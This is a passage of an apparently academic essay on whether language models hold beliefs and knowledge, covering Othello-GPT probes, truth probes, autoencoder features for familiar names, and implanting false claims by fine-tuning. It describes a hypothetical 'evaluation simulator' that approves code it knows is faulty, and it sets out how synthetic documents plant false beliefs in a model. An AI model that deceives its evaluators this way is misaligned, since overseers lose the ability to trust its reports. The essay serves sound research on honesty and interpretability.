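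Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probe scores with a *floor*, the accuracy that somebody could reach from simple facts about the input without the network. In Othello, one can get 80% of squares right by knowing who placed a disc on each square and ignoring every later change of colour. Garg's linear probe for black and white did worse, scoring 74%. His linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap between its floor and perfect accuracy, so the network does keep track of the discs that change colour.

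Other networks, including larger ones, show the same result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned similar features of the board.

### Many small rules

Researchers later found that much of the network consists of narrow rules. In 2024, Lin and colleagues described one unit that follows roughly this rule: if somebody has just played A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on the colours of any of those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other units presumably correct it.

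Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each unit's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units associated with one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the probability the network gave the move fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the first kind of move and 0.76% with the second. These units therefore contribute to the network's predictions, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

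I don't think these rules show that the network has only a set of heuristics and no model of the board. Many of the rules update the board or read from it, so they may be how the network maintains that model.

More awkwardly, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. By then few squares are empty and each is more likely to be legal, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet changing the represented board late in the game still changes the predicted moves as it should, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

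The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues showed this network can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games illegal. Flexible probes still decode more than 90% of squares correctly from this network, which is a good reason not to rely on decoding alone.

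### Does it believe that the square is black?

The evidence is that Othello-GPT represents a square as belonging to the current player, which is different from representing it as black. A person who thinks "that one is mine" and knows that she is playing Black will also believe that the square is black, but nobody has shown that Othello-GPT combines these two facts, and it does not need to do so to predict legal moves.

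We can ask whether the network believes the square is its own. The relevant state carries information about the square, and the network uses it. The state can also be wrong, since after an intervention the network predicts moves that suit a different board from the real one. The state therefore meets the usual conditions for representation. It is also more flexible than the state that distinguishes "keys" from "key", because the network combines it with its states for other squares to work out many different moves.

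But Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board only to predict legal moves. Training on random games gave it no reason to try to win or to prefer one position to another. On Stalnaker's account, a system without desires has no beliefs. Representationalists who require beliefs to play a role in planning would probably also deny that Othello-GPT has them, as they would for Dretske's bacteria.

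An interpretationist can say that the network wants to make a legal move and believes that certain squares are its own. This attribution predicts its moves well, even on impossible boards. But saying that the network lists the legal moves for the board it has stored predicts them equally well and is no more complicated. The attribution works less well for the championship network, because which moves that network treats as legal depends on how the game opened, and this would not happen with a player who had beliefs about the board.

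I think the network trained on random games has beliefs in Chalmers's generalised sense, and that these experiments support no stronger claim.

### Who lives where

Othello has a fixed list of squares, but sentences can express indefinitely many things, and the same words can combine in different ways. If a text contains the sentence "Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France", a probe that only detects names and countries will find all four, but it cannot distinguish this text from one in which Greg lives in France and Laura lives in Italy.

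Feng, Russell and Steinhardt addressed this problem in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Their method first applies ordinary probes to each word to find the names and the countries. It then compares the activations at "Greg" with those at "Italy" and "France", using only a small set of directions that they call the *binding subspace*. In those directions, activations for things that belong together are similar. If "Greg" matches "Italy", the method outputs the proposition LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

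They developed the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the sentences were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. In some tests they got a model to answer unfaithfully, for instance by planting a misleading instruction in the text, but the decoded propositions still tended to be faithful to the text.

This is a step towards decoding the content of an attitude, including how its parts are related, though only for a short list of relations chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence of which attitude the model has. A model that reads a novel must keep track of who lives where in the story, but it need not believe any of it. To find beliefs, we would want to find a state that distinguishes what the model takes to be true from what it has merely read.

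### The search for a truth signal

Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a state in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements, and ran them through a language model. They then trained a small neural network to take the model's activations at the end of each statement and output a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). They trained this classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

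In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. They then tried sentences containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Statements in the test | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
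|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In the last column, the training data included the original version of every test statement and negated statements on the other topic, yet the classifiers still did little better than chance. A classifier that completely ignored the word "not" would have scored under 20% on the negated facts, so these classifiers weren't completely ignoring it. They had picked up something that correlated with truth in one kind of sentence but not in another.

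Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which needs no labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It trains a probe p to give each a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the probe to make this quantity, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

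[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if at least one number is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
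| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the formula always gives 0.99 a better score than 0.6, however unsure the model is, so we can't read the outputs as the model's credences. For the same reason, the method wouldn't show us which questions a model treats as open.

The formula also contains no term for truth. A probe that gave 0.99 to every statement without a "not" and 0.01 to every statement with one would get a nearly perfect score. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations for the two groups of statements separately, to remove the average difference between them. Levinstein and Herrmann found that on their data the probes still consistently learned to detect the negation.

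Their deeper worry would remain even if the probes could handle negation. To train or test a classifier, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. But such statements are also widely believed, easy to check online and likely to appear in textbooks. A classifier that detects any of these properties will score just as well as one that detects truth, and the two will come apart only on the questions that people most want to ask. (Training a model on an invented fact is one way to separate them, and researchers have since tried truth probes on models trained like that.)

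Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's own beliefs. To find out what he believes, we should look at which shares he buys.

### Truth probes that transfer

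These failures come from the first round of experiments. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on matched sets of statements, including negated ones, and tested whether a probe trained on one subject worked on another. They also shifted a model's activations along the direction they had found, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

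In 2026, Garg reexamined these results to test how much of the probes' success could come from wording alone. On number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", a simple classifier that saw only the letters and words, without access to a language model, nearly matched the probes, scoring 97% to 99%. High scores for probes trained and tested on these comparisons are therefore very weak evidence that the probes decode beliefs.

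The transfer results held up much better. Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean. It scored 49%, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 97% on the same test. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish words, while the probes had scored 96% and 99% on models of two sizes.

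This result answers the simplest version of the objection about negation. A probe trained on statements about cities can still work on negated statements about Spanish words, so what it learned can't be a matter of vocabulary. The result doesn't answer the worry about textbooks, because the correct translation of a Spanish word is also the one most Spanish speakers believe is correct.

### Four standards for a belief

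In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether it makes sense to call a representation found by a probe a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. It would be fairer to ask only that its beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but that is much harder to test. *Coherence* means that the beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the decoded belief. The decoding method should also work for sentences joined by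 "and" or "or".

*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works for all subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can reveal beliefs about medicine. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its text, as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, it should stop recommending the umbrella and might suggest the newspaper instead.

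They designed the standards for representations of truth, but it is instructive to apply them to the Othello board as well.

| Standard | Othello board probe | Truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 99.6% of squares at the best layer | 69–97% by topic in Levinstein and Herrmann's test; 97% on Spanish words after training on numbers |
| Coherence | Good for the network trained on random games; poor for the championship network, which treats one board as two | Failed on negation at first; 96–99% on negated statements after training that included negations |
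| Uniformity | The same kind of code for every square, but only one subject | Transfers between some subjects; the direction differs between plain and negated statements about cities |
| Use | Changing a square changes the moves, with about 0.1 errors | Shifting the direction changes judgements of true and false; much less evidence about advice and plans |

The board probe does better on nearly every criterion, but it is the weaker candidate for belief. It is easy to show that it meets the use criterion, because the network has only one task and anyone who knows the rules can say what it should do if a square changes. Herrmann and Levinstein note that beliefs are harder to test this way. A model that aims to inform us and one that aims to deceive us would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. We therefore have to know something about a model's aims before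 we can tell whether it is using a belief properly.

Coherence is also a weaker requirement in Othello than in language. A truth probe has to work for any statement a language can express, including negations and combinations of other statements. Othello has no sentences to negate or combine, so the nearest equivalent to coherence is that the network treats a board position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it.

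Of the four conditions on belief, I find uniformity the least convincing. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it as a practical requirement, and they accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal. But then a lack of uniformity would only make beliefs harder for us to measure, and the model might still have them. A person whose brain stored beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic in different ways would still have both. Use seems much closer to what belief is, and it is the condition on which we have the least evidence about truth probes.

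### Why correct feedback may not produce honest answers

Perhaps we could avoid decoding and train an AI system to tell us what it believes. We can easily check its answers to questions we can answer ourselves, but checking is difficult when the system may know facts that we cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a theorem about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

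They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system itself considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report may be honest without being truthful. For a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one, because the system's best guesses are always right. So rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to make such a system honest.

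Suppose developers train a system to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and reward it for agreeing with an expert engineer. They use only code that the engineer judges accurately. A system that reports whether the code is correct would get full marks, and so would one that reports what the engineer would say. When both later see code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system reports the flaw. The other, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, approves the code, although it may know that the code is faulty.

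The proof generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any system that behaves as well as possible in training. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour in training, so the method could produce a system that always aims at agreement. Nobody can therefore be certain of getting an honest system.

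If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, honest answers lose marks, and *every* system that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes that the system can't predict don't necessarily have this effect.

The word "impossibility" in the title is a little strong. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. Indifference is also a large assumption, since real training methods probably find some solutions much more readily than others. If honest reporting is simpler to learn than a model of the engineer's blind spots, training might usually produce it. But the model of blind spots could be simpler to learn, and good performance in training wouldn't show which one the system had learned.

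Friedl and colleagues also leave open the use of methods that look at more than behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. A working truth probe could distinguish a system that believes the code is faulty from one that has missed the flaw. But somebody has to train the probe, and if they use the engineer's labels, it may learn to detect what the engineer would say, so the same problem would recur in the probe. Contrast-consistent search was attractive because it was meant to work without labels, and a better method of that kind would be valuable.

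Friedl and colleagues also represent the system's beliefs as a causal model of the world from the start, so their theorem is about how to identify beliefs and gives no reason to think that a particular system has any. They further assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. Othello-GPT shows on a small scale how this assumption can fail. Linear probes did poorly when researchers trained them to label pieces as black or white, and much better when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

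## Familiar and unfamiliar names: whether a model knows, and knows when it does not

Suppose a language model correctly gives 1984 as the birth year of the basketball player LeBron James, and a truth probe shows that the model takes this answer to be true. The model might still not know the answer, just as a person wouldn't know it if she believed the right year only because she misread a page about somebody else. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for knowledge that exclude such cases, and some are easier for a model to meet than others.

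Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard definitions of knowledge and worked out how each might apply to a language model. They found inconsistencies and gaps in how research on language models uses the concept.

### Justification, reliability and luck

On the traditional view, knowing something requires a justification for believing it. A model usually can't cite the text from which it learned James's birth year, but most people can't remember where they learned that whales are mammals either. A fairer test is whether a model's confidence responds sensibly to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained evidence for the right answer. They responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, which is a real failing. But these results concern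 evidence in the prompt, and the model's belief about James may rest on thousands of consistent texts in its training data.

Reliabilists require that the method behind a belief usually produce true beliefs, not that the believer have reasons for it. But it is hard to say which method a model used. Answering questions about basketball players may be an unreliable method, because models make up details about obscure players, but recalling facts about players whom the training texts often mention is probably very reliable. The second description is fair only if the model treats famous and obscure players differently. A model that answered with equal confidence in both cases would be like a person who can't tell remembering from guessing. So whether a model knows James's birth year may depend partly on how it responds when it has no answer.

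A correct answer reached by luck also doesn't count as knowledge. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) measured lucky answers in models that could use tools to look things up. Each prompt left out a value that the answer depended on. The experimenters prepared two versions of the hidden facts, so that the same unsupported answer would be right in one and wrong in the other, and the model could not tell which version it was in. In 64 cases that called for evidence, the models gave 21 answers without enough of it, 11 right and 10 wrong. The models were correct in 54 of the 64 cases (84%), but only 43 answers (67%) were both correct and supported.

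A model that does the right thing but explains it wrongly has not necessarily succeeded by luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that it has, and that it therefore lacks knowledge. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum roughly, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. If a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. This explanation is false, but the answer is not lucky, because the method Claude used is a sensible way to add. Claude lacks knowledge of its own workings, but a person can lack that kind of knowledge too and still know the sum.

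Some writers avoid these conditions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs and assesses only their outputs. If a model without access to tracking data writes "Your package arrives Tuesday", the claim is unjustified whatever happened inside the network. This approach is useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it rules out asking what the model knows and fails to express.

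In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) attributes *tacit knowledge* to models, in the sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. This differs from tacit belief, which is something one could easily work out. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a fact if a single internal state helps cause all the behaviour that the fact would explain. For example, the same state would have to help cause a model's answers when it gives James's birth year and when it says whether he is older than a teammate. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions, but Budding argues that language models can. Her proposal gives researchers something definite to look for in a network. But since tacit knowledge does not require justification, it is closer to belief, as discussed in earlier sections, than to knowledge as most philosophers understand it.

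One could also say that a model has *instrumental* knowledge, meaning abilities to do certain things with information. The model plainly has some knowledge of James in that sense. How much it understands about him would then depend on how much those abilities draw on a model of the world.

### Taking activations apart

If a model treats familiar and unfamiliar names differently, some internal state must differ between them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a state with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that breaks activations down into simpler parts.

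Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labels. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything alone, because each helps to represent many things. The autoencoder approximates the list as a sum of directions from a much larger dictionary, which has 16,384 entries in one widely used version:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength with which that direction is present. The last term, b, is the same for every activation. During training, the autoencoder learns directions and strengths that make this quantity as small as possible:

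‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of strengths that are not zero)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list, x̂, is from the original. The second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Because of this penalty, any one activation uses only a few directions, and many of the directions correspond to something recognisable.

A direction in the dictionary, together with its strength, is a *feature*. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting texts in which it is active and looking for what the texts have in common. Their description is a hypothesis, and another autoencoder might divide the same activations differently.

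### Michael Jordan and Michael Joordan

Ferrando and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2 on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledge that a model can correctly guess a fact about somebody it knows nothing about, so these labels also depend a little on luck.

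They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names would score 0.8. They wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds.

The best feature for known names was active on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men". The best feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men". It was also active on "Michael Joordan", which a basketball fan would read as a typing error and still know the man's sport, so the feature seems to respond to whether the model recognises the name as written. The unknown-name feature was also active more often, and the known-name feature less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models'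 training data ended.

The researchers then added each direction to the activations at the end of a name and at the end of the question containing it. They tested the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. After they added the unknown-name direction, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly rarer, and the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it normally said it had no information about. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could use the unknown-name direction, refusals became much rarer.

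The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the activations themselves. But random features added at the same strength served as a control, so strength alone doesn't explain the effects. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, showed similar but weaker effects.

The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, which only predicts text, and the refusals came from the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that when Google trained Gemma to decline questions, the training used a distinction already present in the base model.

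The directions affect attention as well as refusals. In a transformer, *attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and some carry facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more strongly to known names, and adding the unknown-name direction weakens their attention even to a known name.

This makes the refusals hard to interpret. When the steered model declines a question about a famous player, it may still have the answer available and wrongly represent itself as lacking it. Or the intervention may have cut off its access to the answer, so that it temporarily doesn't know. One could test this by making the steered model answer anyway and checking whether it is correct. The invented answer about Wilson Brown is easier to interpret. Adding a direction can't supply facts about a player who doesn't exist, so the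 model had no answer and responded as if it had one.

### Declining by default

Anthropic traced the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines by default. When a user asks a question, a *circuit* (a group of features that influence one another) leads the model to reply that it has too little information. Features for known names suppress this circuit when the question is about Michael Jordan, so Claude answers. Nothing suppresses it for an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin, and Claude declines. When the researchers activated the known-name features for the question about Batkin, Claude replied quite consistently that he plays chess.

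A circuit that is active by default can still represent something about a particular name, because its activity varies with what the model can answer and the model's reply depends on that activity. Similarly, a motel may leave its "vacancy" sign on until the last room is taken, and drivers can still learn from the sign whether there is a room.

Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get an interesting effect. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

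Claude can also give wrong answers without any intervention. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Some of the features for known names were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined that question too.

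If the function of these features is to represent whether Claude can answer the question, they misrepresented the Karpathy case. If their function is only to represent whether a name is familiar, they were right about Karpathy, and the mistake was treating familiarity as a sign that Claude had the answer. The second reading fits the misspelled Jordan example better, and it explains why Claude fails on questions about unfamiliar facts concerning familiar people. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports a similar conclusion, that language models' internal states mainly reflect whether they are recalling knowledge, not whether what they say is true.

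### Predicting one's own mistakes

A model might do better if it judged each answer instead of relying on the name. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could evaluate their own answers and give calibrated confidence scores. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. This was an important early result, but calibrated scores do not necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 62% of questions right and reported 62% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated.

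Researchers therefore also measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that scored 0.73 when they measured it just before the model answered. The same feature is active on ordinary sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

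Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested whether a model's uncertainty and its mistakes have the same internal source. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions with four options, and measured uncertainty by the *entropy* of the probabilities p₁ to p₄ that the model assigned to the options:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

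With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.39 if the model gives each option 25%, and about 0.17 if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. The researchers called the model confident on the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest, and left out the rest. To find features for uncertainty, they looked only at correct answers and compared the uncertain ones with the confident ones. To find features for error, they looked only at confident answers and compared the wrong ones with the right ones. They then suppressed features of each kind to see their effects.

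| Features more active when the model is | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, in the first comparison only | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single feature cost 10.2 points of accuracy in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Wrong, in the second comparison only | 255 | 3,778 | Average change of 0.03 points or less |
| Uncertain and wrong, in both comparisons | 102 | 934 | Suppressing a selected group raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

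The last row contains the best evidence that a model's confidence can rise with little change in its accuracy. Suppressing 55 of these features in Llama made it far more confident, cutting its average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, but only raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing the same number of random features in each layer had almost no effect.

The evidence for separate error features is weaker. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's error features were still classified as such. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for those that would pass by chance. Some of the error features may be chance findings, which would explain why suppressing them had so little effect. It would also be surprising if a model had a reliable internal sign of its confident mistakes but did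 not use it.

The uncertainty features have a different problem. Some of them must do more than register doubt, because suppressing them reduced accuracy. Suppressing a feature that only registered doubt should make the model more confident without making it less accurate. Patel and colleagues allow that some of the features may also encode a question's difficulty or subject.

The study also compared using the network's features to decide when Llama should abstain with letting Llama decide for itself. A simple classifier that used three features from a single layer predicted whether Llama's answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.79. When Llama answered only the questions that the classifier rated at least 60% likely to be answered correctly, it answered 53% of all the questions and got 81% of those right. When the researchers instead added "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama answered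 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right.

Much of that difference comes from how many questions each method skips. With a lower threshold, the classifier let Llama answer 90% of the questions, and it got 66% right, only two points more than when it chose which ones to answer itself. The classifier mainly allows much more caution when caution is worthwhile, which Llama does not manage on its own. Both models in this study are small, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for questions without fixed options.

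### Having no answer, registering that, and keeping the question open

People describe all these results by saying that a model "knows what it doesn't know". The phrase conflates three states. A printed encyclopedia with no entry for Wilson Brown lacks his birth year, and nothing in the book represents the gap. A library catalogue that displays "no results" registers the gap but does nothing more about it. Eli, the passenger who wonders whether his platform has changed, registers the gap and also keeps the question open, since further information would settle something for him. Dana presumably realises that she doesn't know about the platform but does not keep the question open.

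Models lack many answers, but a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the right one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) concerns cases in which a model makes up an answer although researchers can decode the right one from it. Ferrando and colleagues reduced the risk of misclassifying a known name by counting a name as unknown only if the model failed on every fact about it.

The experiments give some support to the claim that models also represent gaps in their knowledge. The features for known and unknown names carry information about what the model can answer, affect whether it answers, and can cause errors. But they more plausibly represent "this name is unfamiliar" than "I don't have the answer to this question". If they represented the latter, they should distinguish between a question the model can answer and one it can't, even when both are about the same person. The model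 should also be able to use them when someone asks what it knows. Claude failed the first test when asked about Karpathy. Gemma did badly on the second when Ferrando and colleagues asked it, "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the directions that strongly affected refusals changed this only a little.

The uncertainty that Patel and colleagues measured is about the world, so it is not a representation of ignorance either. A model that divides its probability among four options is unsure which is right, but a person can be unsure whether a shop is open without thinking about her own mind. So models fall well short of the idealised agent in the logic, who always knows what she does not know. They have a useful but crude signal that correlates with ignorance, and training has taught them to decline questions based on it.

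Nothing in these experiments shows a model keeping a question open. Once a model declines to answer, the matter ends, as it does for the library catalogue. In Carruthers's theory of curiosity, an animal attends more closely to something it can't identify, whereas Gemma's attention heads attend less to an unfamiliar name. This counts against curiosity in Gemma, but the comparison is only suggestive because "attention" is a technical term when applied to models. The feature that is active on "remains under investigation" may represent that something is unsettled, but a journalist can write that phrase without wondering about the fire.

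Most of these experiments could not have detected such a state, because the model had to answer at once and could not look anything up. The models in *Why Didn't It Check?* had tools but still gave a final answer without the evidence they needed in 21 of 64 cases. A separate program, not the models themselves, then detected the unsupported answers and requested the missing evidence. With that evidence, the models corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven that had been right by luck.

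## Implanted falsehoods: how deeply a model holds what it was trained to say

When a model gives the right birth year for a basketball player, it is hard to tell whether it believes the answer or has only learned which words tend to follow the question. Researchers have more control when they implant a false claim themselves, because they know where the model got the claim and can compare the model with a copy that never learned it. They can look for situations in which believing the claim would lead to different behaviour from merely repeating it. For example, a cook who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will set her oven a hundred degrees too high, while a cook who has only memorised the sentence might not.

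Implanted false claims also help test whether truth probes detect only what people widely accept. If a probe classifies an invented claim as true, it can't be responding to the claim's truth or popularity.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Early methods changed one fact at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues first used *causal tracing* to look for where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and saved its activations. Next they ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a few of the saved activations each time. If this brought "Seattle" back, the restored activations carried information that the model needed.

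Many of the decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues therefore changed the weights of one middle layer so that the model would associate "Eiffel Tower" with Rome instead of Paris. The edited model placed the tower in Rome even when they worded the prompt differently.

But the edit worked in only one direction. When asked about famous sights in Rome, the model did not mention the Eiffel Tower. The edit had attached the new location to the activations that the tower's name produces, and a question about Rome doesn't contain that name. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could say where it was and also name it as one of the city's sights.

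### Teaching a model with invented documents

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. They then continue training the model under study on these documents, using the same word-prediction task as in its original training. The model thus acquires the claim much as it acquired most of its knowledge. Researchers can do this without knowing where the model stores a fact.

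Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two others, using 24 false claims and mainly Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used a detailed description of a world in which it was true to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They added an equal number of ordinary web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

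The second method was to put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Claude, a model from Anthropic, wrote 20 persuasive versions of each prompt, and Slocum and colleagues kept the most effective one. The third method was AlphaEdit, which was developed from Meng's method. AlphaEdit can handle only short statements, so they split each description into single sentences and edited those into the model.

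Nine of the claims were egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) or that the Berlin Wall was a hoax. Five were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five contradicted events in the model's training data, such as that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 (they voted to keep them). The last five concerned events after the training data ended, so the model had nothing to unlearn.

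Slocum and colleagues tested the models in three ways, which suit different theories of belief.

| Test | Example | Theory it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Write code for a smart oven, without any mention of the claim | Interpretationism, because a belief should predict what a system does in new situations |
| Robustness | Defend the claim in a debate | Dispositionalism, because a believer tends to stand by a claim and draw on it when challenged |
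| Internal representation | Process the claim while a truth probe reads the activations | Representationalism, because a belief needs an internal state with the right content |

### Using the claim

The prompted and fine-tuned models usually relied on the false claims in practical tasks, unless the claims were egregious. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. In another test of generality, models had to roughly estimate quantities that depend on the claim only through several steps. When asked what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run, a fine-tuned model reasoned from 450°F. The false law of gravity also affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the fine-tuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

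Slocum and colleagues also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents. These models did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Direct questions alone would therefore not have revealed the difference between learning the wording of a claim and connecting it with other knowledge.

However, these tests can't show that a model believes the claim, because the prompted models passed them too. A model could pass them just by following its instructions.

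### Defending it

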